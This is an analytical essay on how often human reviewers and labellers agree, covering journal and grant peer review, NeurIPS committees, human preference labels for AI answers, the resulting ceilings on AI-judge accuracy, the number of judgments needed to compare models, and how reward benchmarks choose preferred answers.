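*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of one review was 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.40. The average fell to 0.23 in a second calculation, which assumes that every study measured the same underlying reliability and so gives large studies much more weight. Studies that reported kappa instead averaged 0.17.

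The two averages differ because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, and the coefficients they report imply a steeper fall, to about 0.30. They attribute this to publication bias, where a small study gets published only if it finds high agreement. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported higher reliability. The true figure is therefore probably nearer the bottom of the range from 0.23 to 0.34. Over that range, a judge that followed the consensus exactly would order 66% to 70% of random pairs the same way as one reviewer, compared with 67% to 69% at NeurIPS.

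### Grant proposals reviewed twice

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an early repeat-review experiment in Science in 1981. It used 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of three fields. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent each proposal to about four new reviewers. The researchers then ranked the proposals in each field by average rating, once using the original reviews and once using the new ones. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The researchers called these cases reversals and concluded that a proposal's fate was about half luck.

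Harnad (1985) objected in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* that nobody had made a second funding decision. NSF officials also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they consulted a panel that the experiment did not reproduce. Harnad added that counting reversals was only a more dramatic way to present the correlations between the two rounds' average ratings, which were 0.60 to 0.66. The arithmetic supports this, since normally distributed scores with those correlations would put 27% to 30% of proposals in the top half in one round and the bottom half in the other.

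The 25% reversal rate at NSF resembles the disagreement rates at NeurIPS, but chance would produce 50% at NSF and only about 35% at NeurIPS. If NeurIPS had accepted half of its papers in 2021, its committees would have disagreed on about 30% of them, judging by the correlation between their scores. By this measure, NSF reviewers were at most slightly more consistent than those at NeurIPS.

*The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993; first published in 1991) put the reliability of a single review in the NSF experiment at 0.25 to 0.37. Later studies of whole funding programmes found similar values. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reported 0.26 for 8,329 Austrian proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284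 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found values from 0.18 to 0.29. These funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to raise the reliability of the average score to 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

### Different fields, and good and bad submissions

In the NSF data, reviewers of physics proposals agreed no more than reviewers of economics proposals. In the original reviews, reliability was 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. In the repeat reviews, the three fields were almost level, at 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Cole replied to Cicchetti that low reliability reflects a lack of consensus at the research frontier in every discipline.

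Bornmann and colleagues also found no effect of discipline, but only seven of their estimates came from the natural sciences, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. In Norway, reviewers' scores differed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and natural science, but the gap between these fields was only 13% of the average disagreement. In the Austrian study, reliability was highest in the humanities. These two findings are compatible because reliability also depends on how much the proposals differ from each other.

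Reviewers seem to agree more about bad submissions than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of research funding applications scored from 1 (best) to 5, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the strongest. Yet their scores were further apart on the weaker applications. The funding line was at 2, so scores of 3 and 4 counted as agreement, while scores of 1.5 and 2.5 counted as disagreement.

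The NeurIPS results show that a low acceptance rate alone can make reviewers agree more on rejections than on acceptances. In 2021 the second committee confirmed 85% of the first committee's rejections but only 49% of its acceptances. Two committees choosing papers at random at the same acceptance rate would have agreed on 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. Both observed figures are about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so they are not evidence that bad papers are easier to recognise.

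### When only strong proposals are compared

One of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, had the smallest disagreements between reviewers and the lowest reliability. Its scores covered the narrowest range, so there was little difference between applications for reviewers to agree on. A similar effect may explain some of the conflict with *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement in a European Union scheme where most proposals were strong.

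The range of quality among proposals matters most in interpreting two studies of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which found far lower reliability than studies elsewhere. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. The average of three reviewers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single review.

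In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers to score 25 NIH cancer-research applications, and also found a reliability of about 0.08. In a further analysis of 83 ratings from 43 reviewers, published in 2018, Pier's group estimated the reliability at exactly zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. Other writers cited this estimate as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

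Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this reading is mistaken because NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects. Reliability is Q / (Q + E), where Q is the variance between proposals and E is the remaining variance. Removing the weak proposals reduces Q but does not change E, so reliability falls even if reviewers are just as careful.

Small samples can also produce reliability estimates of zero. The usual estimate compares the spread of the proposals' average scores with the spread that noise alone would produce, and it is zero whenever the observed spread is no larger. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated the reliability of one review at 0.37 across 72 applications with three reviews each. When they repeated the calculation for only the top few applications,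 several of the estimates were exactly zero.

That demonstration somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the authors selected the top applications using the same scores they then analysed. In the NIH studies, an earlier panel had made the selection. To estimate the effect there, suppose one review has a reliability of 0.37 across all applications and scores are normally distributed. Funding exactly the best 18% would cut Q by about 79% and reduce reliability to 0.11. Funding the 18% with the highest average from three reviewers would cut Q by only about half, because some weaker applications would get through, and reliability would be about 0.22.

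| Study | Applications | Reliability of one review | Ceiling against one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchetti | NSF, half funded and half rejected | 0.25–0.37 | 67–71% |
| Mutz and colleagues | Austria, full range | 0.26 | 67% |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Norway, full range | 0.18–0.29 | 64–68% |
| Erosheva and colleagues | US biomedical programme, full range | 0.37 | 71% |
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 59% |
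| Pier and colleagues | NIH, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 59% |

A restricted range and a small sample together could therefore produce an estimate of zero. They explain the result from Forscher and colleagues less fully, because that study had many more reviews and used the original, rejected versions of half its proposals. Pier and colleagues also used rejected versions of nine of their 25 applications, although Erosheva and colleagues describe the set as roughly the top 18%. Both NIH studies replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, which may have hidden reputations that reviewers would otherwise have agreed about.

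The objection does not change the single-reviewer figures for full ranges of proposals, which are only about 0.2 to 0.4. Erosheva and colleagues report reliabilities above 0.6 for full ranges and call this good agreement, but their figures appear to be for the average of about three reviewers. If each review has a reliability of 0.37, the average of three has a reliability of 0.64.

The objection also does not raise the ceiling for a judge tested only on strong proposals, because the reference labels for those proposals are mostly noise. Reviewers might be able to tell the best proposals apart if asked to compare only those, but NIH scores can't show whether they could, because NIH instructs reviewers to use a scale that covers every application.

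*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes low reliability between reviewers as an upper bound on how well an AI could agree with them. But the upper bound on the correlation is the square root of the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.26, an AI judge's correlation with one Austrian reviewer could reach 0.51. The paper also describes grant scores as substantially less consistent than journal reviews, but any difference is probably small because the full-range figures for the two overlap.

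### Correcting harsh and lenient reviewers

Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers removes little of the disagreement. In the variances Cortes and Lawrence published for NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' offsets account for 0.24 of the 2.79 total, or about 9%. Removing them raises the reliability of one review from 0.46 to 0.50 and the ceiling against one reviewer from 74% to 75%. It also shrinks the typical gap between two reviewers' marks for the same paper by about 8%. Even if the published variance for paper quality is too high, the offsets' share of the total stays the same.

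Subtracting each reviewer's average mark, the simplest correction, can make marks less accurate. The average also depends on which papers the reviewer received, so a reviewer given weak papers looks harsh. With the 2014 variances, the corrected mark is a worse guide to quality than the original unless the reviewer has marked at least about a dozen papers. A model that estimates paper quality and leniency together, as Cortes and Lawrence's did, can avoid this by making smaller corrections for reviewers who have marked few papers.

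Calibrating reviewers also brings only small gains in grant review. When Hesselberg and colleagues put every Norwegian reviewer's scores on a common scale, average disagreement fell by about 1.5%. Forscher and colleagues estimate that rating the significance of an NIH proposal with a reliability of 0.5 requires 21 reviewers if differences in leniency count as error and 17 if only the ranking matters. Most disagreement comes from reviewers' reactions to particular proposals, and adjusting for each reviewer's general leniency cannot remove it.

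Having the same people read everything is a more thorough solution. In an Australian trial described by Bornmann and colleagues, a few expert readers each scored all the proposals in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers, their combined ratings of the researchers, rather than the projects, had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for one reader. Forscher and colleagues also found the most agreement about the investigator, and suggest that reviewers may simply be counting grants and publications. Counting these would make scores more reliable but not necessarily more accurate.

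There is little evidence that training or expertise makes reviewers more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works. In their own data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others. They suggest that experts notice more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ, but experts may also have received the most complex applications.

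### Panel discussion

Funding panels usually discuss proposals before giving final scores. To test the effect of discussion, Pier and colleagues divided their reviewers into four panels that followed NIH procedures. In each panel, three members scored each application in advance, then the panel discussed the half with the better scores and everyone present gave a final score. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

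| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Scores within each panel converged, while the differences between panels grew. Video recordings show how this can happen. In one meeting, all three reviewers announced a score of 4, and the chair remarked that this was very favourable given the concerns they had raised. All three then changed their scores to 5, though a panel with a different chair might have kept the 4.

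The finding on agreement between panels is less secure than the finding on agreement within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and these were among the stronger ones, so the restricted-range problem applies here too. The growth in the differences between panels just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). But Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability in that case either. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees' scores hardly changed during discussion.

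A ceiling based on the within-panel agreement of 0.665 would therefore be too high, because an outside judge can predict only the part of a panel's verdict that another panel would share. The experiment also supports the previous section's suggestion that reviewers' influence on each other inflated the estimate of paper quality at NeurIPS in 2014.

### Authors' confidence in their own papers

Calibration can also mean how well stated confidence matches results. If authors are well calibrated, 70% of the papers they give a 70% chance of acceptance get in. The NeurIPS 2021 organisers asked authors for such forecasts in a survey that Rastogi and colleagues analysed separately. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' summary, the median forecast was about 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of the papers.

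The median forecast alone shows overconfidence. At least half of the forecasts were about 70% or higher, so if authors had been well calibrated, those papers alone would have produced an overall acceptance rate of at least 35%. Randomness in reviewing makes high confidence even harder to justify. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, even papers between the top 3% and the top 10% had only a 75% chance of acceptance, so a forecast of 70% was reasonable for only a small minority of submissions.

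The survey also asked authors to rank their own papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher about a third of the time. Co-authors ranking their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, so the authors' disagreements with the conference don't necessarily mean that reviewers made the wrong choice.

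Co-authors ranking their own papers agree on about 67% of pairs, compared with about 60% for two NeurIPS reviewers comparing random papers. Hasty reading is unlikely to explain much of the co-authors' disagreement, because they know their papers far better than any reviewer does. Their task may also be harder than the reviewers', because papers from one group are probably closer in quality. Their 67% agreement rate implies that an AI evaluator's ceiling against one co-author's rankings is 79% or lower.

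### Authors' rankings and checklists

Adding reviewers is the most dependable way to reduce noise, but it takes a lot of work. Using what authors know about their own papers takes less. The statistician Weijie Su proposed asking authors with several submissions to rank them, then replacing the review scores with the closest set of scores that follows the ranking. If two papers average 6.5 and 5.5 and their author prefers the second, both get 6.0. If the author's ranking matches the order of the reviewers' scores, the scores stay the same.

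When the author's ranking is correct, this adjustment never increases the total squared error of the scores, but an incorrect ranking can increase it. The disagreement between co-authors is therefore a concern, since the adjusted scores may depend on which of them supplies the ranking. The method also cannot adjust the score of an author with only one submission.

Liu and colleagues found in their analysis of the NeurIPS reviews that reviewers often miss points that other reviewers raise. In October 2026, they tried to direct reviewers' attention with a checklist. A language model extracted criticisms from past reviews, kept those that could be checked against the paper itself, and grouped similar ones together. Very broad items apply to almost any paper and very narrow ones rarely recur, so the researchers chose the version of the list for which two reviewers of the same paper raised matching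 items most often, compared with reviewers of different papers. For both NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2022, that version had 100 items. A language model fills in the checklist for each new paper, and reviewers see the result before they score the paper.

A shared checklist makes reviewers more consistent, but it may also push them all in the same direction. If one unaided review has variance V, the average of m reviews has an expected squared error of V/m. With the checklist the error is V′/m + b², where V′ is the new variance and b is the shift in the average score. The checklist therefore helps only if

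m < (V − V′) / b²

A checklist that improves the decisions of three reviewers could make those of a panel of thirty worse.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations with language models as reviewers. In these, the checklist reduced the squared error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on 30 NeurIPS papers and by 21% on 30 ICLR papers. Simulated reviewers may disagree for different reasons than people do, so these percentages may not apply to a real conference.

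Liu and colleagues also tested the NeurIPS checklist with 20 human participants, and using it lowered the squared error of their paper ranking from 0.48 to 0.22. This is encouraging, but the study was small and measured error against the order from NeurIPS 2021, which is also noisy. Because the checklist came from reviews for the same conference, participants may have learned what NeurIPS reviewers tend to care about without becoming better judges of quality.

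A related limitation is that the simulations define the correct score as the average that unaided reviewers would give. If most reviewers overlook a broken proof, a checklist that alerts them to it therefore increases the measured error.

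## How often people agree on which AI answer is better

When two people must each pick the better of two AI answers, they usually agree 70% to 80% of the time. Two NeurIPS reviewers would put two random papers in the same order only about 60% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so people judging AI answers get 40% to 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the reviewers get 20%. A label ceiling based on peer review is therefore too low for most preference data, though people comparing two very similar answers agree only slightly more often than reviewers do.

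### Agreement rates since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early attempt to train a language model on people's comparisons. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same text and agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used a similar method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and they agreed on 72.6% of pairs. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so some of this agreement comes from a shared understanding of the task.

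MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to these questions. They agreed on 63% of first-part comparisons when a tie counted as a third verdict, and on 81% when the researchers left ties out. The voting page showed GPT-4's verdict to anyone who disagreed with it, and people were willing to change their vote in 34% of these cases. The votes are therefore independent only if the analysis used people's first choices.

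In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. Agreement was much higher in *TaP* (2025), where people checking 300 pairs agreed on nearly 80%.

Professionals judging longer work do not agree more often. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks such as preparing a budget or a legal memo, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked people from 44 occupations to compare a model's work in their field with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for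 DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs.

In HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, physicians instead decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a stated criterion, such as advising the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time.

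| Data | Judges | Ties | Two people agree | Ceiling against one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Paid labellers | Two verdicts assumed | 72% | 72–83% |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors | Two verdicts assumed | 73% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors | Two verdicts assumed | 77% | 77–87% |
| MT-Bench, first part | Mostly graduate students | Left out | 81% | 81–89% |
| MT-Bench, first part | Mostly graduate students | Third verdict | 63% | 63–78% |
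| MultiPref | Screened experts | Third verdict | 50% | 50–67% |
| TaP | Human annotators | Two verdicts assumed | 80% | 80–89% |
| GDPval | Professionals | Half credit | 71% | 71–82% |
| Research reports | Experts | Two verdicts assumed | 71% | 71–83% |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Not possible | 78% | 78–87% |

The ranges come from the formula in the first section. With three possible verdicts, the upper limit changes to

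C ≤ (1 + √(6A − 2)) / 3

The two-verdict limits also apply to GDPval's agreement score, even though it gives half credit. This is because each grader in effect judges whether the model's work is at least as good as the expert's and whether it is better, and the score is the average agreement on these two yes-or-no questions.

Raw agreement overstates reliability on HealthBench. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so an AI judge that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of their labels without reading the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4, close to the 0.35 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees.

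The experiment with summaries suggests that the true ceiling is near the top of its range. When the researchers replaced one labeller's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair had been either unanimous or evenly split, the majority would have done no better than one labeller. If people had split in the same proportion on every pair, the gain would have been about six points. Taken at face value, the actual gain of five points puts the ceiling between 80% and 83%. That estimate treats labellers and researchers as one pool, and a sampling error of two points would widen it considerably.

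### Two mistaken upper bounds

The paper on research reports calls the experts' 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound. Its model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the ceiling could be as high as 83% when the model is scored against one expert, and 92% against a majority of three, so the model may be close to its limit or well below it.

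The MT-Bench paper avoids that mistake and proposes a better upper bound, the rate at which one person agrees with the majority. That rate is 90% for first-part questions when ties are excluded.

That figure is too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. With two votes per question, and half credit when they differ, this calculation always gives the midpoint between the agreement rate and 100%. All four of the paper's upper bounds are within a percentage point of that midpoint, for both parts of the questions, with and without ties. Two people who voted by tossing coins would agree half the time and get an upper bound of 75%, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time.

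The formula puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench could be at the ceiling or several points below it. GPT-4 also had an easier set of comparisons than the people did. The researchers gave it each pair once with the answers in each order, and counted a tie if its verdict changed. Leaving out ties therefore removed many of the comparisons that were hard for GPT-4 to decide.

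### Why the rates differ

Agreement rises as the gap in quality between the two answers widens. In the summary experiment, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where the same model wrote both summaries, and about 80% of the easiest, where a person wrote one and a weaker model wrote the other. In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

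Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref, where experts and crowdworkers reached different majority verdicts on 48% to 51% of pairs, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. This is weak evidence against the other results, because a better model does not always give the better answer. Each group also had only two people, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided many of the majority verdicts.

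Many of the older rates come from comparisons between strong and weak models. MT-Bench, for example, compared GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B, a small model that people rarely preferred. A company comparing two versions of its best model today should expect less than 81% agreement, and so a lower ceiling.

People also agree more when the task is clear. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the conversation was clear but medical knowledge was uncertain, so physicians can agree on how to handle an open medical question. For research reports, agreement (kappa) was 0.50 in law and regulation and 0.35 in the arts.

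Expertise and effort have no consistent effect on agreement. InstructGPT's unscreened contractors agreed more than the screened ones, and GDPval's professionals agreed about as often as contractors had in 2022, even though they spent an hour on each comparison. But these groups judged different material, so we can't tell from the figures how experts and novices would compare if they judged the same pairs with equal care. Discussion has a much larger effect. Researchers comparing summaries agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the pairs, but as with the grant panels, an outside judge could not expect to predict what each group would decide.

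How ties are counted can affect the agreement rate more than all of these differences. Leaving ties out raised the MT-Bench agreement rate by 18 percentage points, even though people's judgments of the answers were the same.

In some ways, peer review studies understate the ceiling for chat preferences, because reviewers have a harder task. They score long, technical papers on different subjects one at a time and often miss problems that other reviewers notice, whereas a person comparing chatbot answers sees two replies to the same request side by side. In other ways, the studies overstate the ceiling. The NeurIPS ceilings apply to random pairs of papers from the full range of submissions, but developers often compare answers of similar quality. Conferences also average several reviews, while many preference datasets have one label per pair. For two answers from the same strong model, with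 one label, the 65% agreement on the hardest summaries may be the best guide, and it implies a ceiling of 65% to 77%.

### Taste and inconsistency

As the first section noted, repeating comparisons with the same people helps to separate taste from inconsistency. Let R be how often a person repeats their own choice, and A how often two people agree. If both verdicts are equally common, the variance in verdicts divides into

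- consensus: 2A − 1
- stable differences between people: 2(R − A)
- inconsistency within each person: 2(1 − R)

Suppose two people agree on 65% of pairs. If each person makes the same choice 90% of the time when judging a pair again, then 30% of the variance in choices is consensus, 50% is stable personal taste and 20% is inconsistency. If people repeat only 68% of their choices, consensus still accounts for 30%, but taste falls to 6% and inconsistency rises to 64%.

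Whether people repeat 90% or 68% of their choices, a judge that predicts only the consensus can match an individual at most 77% of the time, however many labels a developer collects. A judge that also accounted for the user's tastes could reach 95% in the first case, which makes personalisation promising, but only 80% in the second, where it would help very little.

The best evidence that differences in taste cause disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately for helpfulness. After setting aside pairs on which people had at most a slight preference, they found that labellers favoured different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read a sample of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

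| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labelling mistakes. They show convincingly that reasonable people could prefer either answer in most of these pairs. But they inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the labellers, and no labeller judged the same pair twice. Someone with no strong view about length might pick the long answer one day and the short one another, and the pair would still appear in the table as a disagreement about length.

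Limited retesting suggests that people often change their minds about which answer is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points, but it is close to how often two different people agree in other studies.

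*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people rated on a 100-point scale. It found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by 15 points or more. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were exactly identical, and attributed 57% of them to people having no real preference. That 57% does not apply to ratings in general, because it covers only inconsistent cases.

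Inconsistent ratings may also be biased. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a request was, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not remove such a bias. But part of the difference may be an artefact, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

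Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency account for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the other 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. This figure overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for how good each reply was, so it also includes differences between replies that physicians agreed about. If two physicians disagree 22% of the time, disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 60% of the variance. HealthBench has no repeated judgments, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement is taste and how much is inconsistency.

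Differences between groups of labellers are also hard to establish with few labels per pair of answers. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, and found that the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Chance could produce this result even if experts and crowdworkers had the same taste. If all four people came from one pool that split 80 to 20 on every pair, the two groups would pick opposite winners 11% of the time when each group was unanimous.

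Larger panels would settle some of these questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended answers, collected 25 ratings for each item, 31,250 in total. That is enough to estimate a ceiling directly with little bias, and to tell a 60/40 split from a near-unanimous choice. But 25 ratings from 25 different people cannot show whether any of them would choose the same answer again.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

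Disagreement also makes it expensive to find out which of two models people prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates the cost from the margin δ, the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. With n judgments, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). To have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, δ must be 3.24 times as large, which gives

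n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A model that wins 60% of comparisons needs about 260 judgments, one that wins 55% needs about 1,050, and one that wins 52% needs about 6,600. These totals exclude ties.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. In the paper's tables, the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes had a median margin of 0.32, which needs only 26 judgments. For these pairs, the tables do not support the abstract's description of most comparisons as having small margins. Six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the typical one needed about 500 judgments. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were this close, and the typical one needed nearly 1,900.

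Small margins are probably more common in development, where engineers compare a model with a slightly altered version of itself. Lee is right that an inconclusive test here does not show that the models are equally good. The paper also proves that when the difference between two models consists of small differences across many kinds of prompt, choosing prompts cleverly cannot substantially reduce the number of judgments needed to detect it.

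The label ceiling is one reason that comparing two models takes so many judgments. Suppose the consensus prefers a new model's answer on 60% of prompts, and one person's label matches the consensus 75% of the time, whichever model the consensus prefers. The new model then wins only 55% of the votes (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Its lead over an even split falls from 10 points to 5, so detecting that lead takes about four times as many judgments.

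Asking five people about each prompt does not reduce the number of judgments needed to choose between two models. In the first section's example, where the ceiling against one person is 75%, a majority of five matches the consensus 84% of the time. The new model would win about 57% of the majority votes, and detecting this would take about 570 prompts, or 2,850 judgments, compared with 1,050 with one person per prompt. It is better to spend each extra judgment on a new prompt. Several labels per prompt are more useful for testing a judge, because the judge's score on each item depends on how reliable that item's label is.

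### Agreement between AI judges and people varies by task

Developers can infer little about how well an AI judge will do on other tasks from a good result on chatbot answers. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items and tested 11 language models on it. The tasks include rating translations, checking reasoning, spotting unsafe conversations and choosing which of two answers follows an instruction.

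GPT-4o, one of the two best models on categorical labels such as yes or no, had an average kappa of 0.28. Its kappa ranged from 0.84 on one of the instruction-following datasets to −0.24 on one of the safety datasets, where it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. On numerical ratings, its correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.82 for the quality of mathematical reasoning to 0.17 for one set of translations. The models date from 2024, so these levels are out of date. The safety results are also partly an artefact, because models often refused to judge unsafe material and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

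Differences in human agreement explain only part of this variation. For many of the datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper bound from how well one person's ratings matched everyone's combined ratings, and most AI scores were well below it. The bound is inflated because the combined ratings include that person's own, as on MT-Bench. But one person's ratings also contain noise that an AI judge need not share, which biases the bound downward. On cooking recipes, GPT-4o scored 0.78, above the estimated bound of 0.65.

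All the models matched non-experts' numerical ratings better than they matched experts'. Jha found the same tendency in three newer AI judges, which agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts. The cause is unknown. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may both rely on surface features, while Jha suggests that developers may have trained the judges mostly on crowdworkers' preferences. Either way, an AI judge's agreement with crowdworkers will tend to overstate its agreement with experts.

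## Reward benchmarks and the highest score their labels allow

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark before they use one to train a chatbot. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the preferred answer highest. Developers can also test AI judges on the same items by having them pick the best answer.

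The best models now score about 96% on some reward benchmarks and only 80% to 85% on others, partly because researchers label the answers in different ways. If one person's vote decides which answer is preferred, people disagree enough to keep the highest score the labels allow well below 100%. A score near 100% is possible if the preferred answer is correct and the others contain errors, but such a benchmark leaves out most of the cases people would argue about.

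### How researchers choose the preferred answer

The first widely used reward benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has almost 3,000 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that many of the pairs came from existing chatbot tests, with labels checked by hand. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or test whether a model prefers a refusal when a request calls for one.

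*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have three rejected answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. This format alone lowers scores, because a model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat all three rejected answers only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

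The labels in RewardBench 2 come from a different procedure for each topic:

- For factual questions, two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers spot-checked the results.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, a program checked whether each answer complied.
- For mathematics, the researchers took the most common answer as a provisional key and then checked every item by hand.
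- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rules and the researchers checked every item.
- For staying on topic, a language model answered a slightly altered prompt to produce the rejected answers. The researchers checked this method but not each item.
- A final set has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and tests whether a model scores all of them above the wrong ones.

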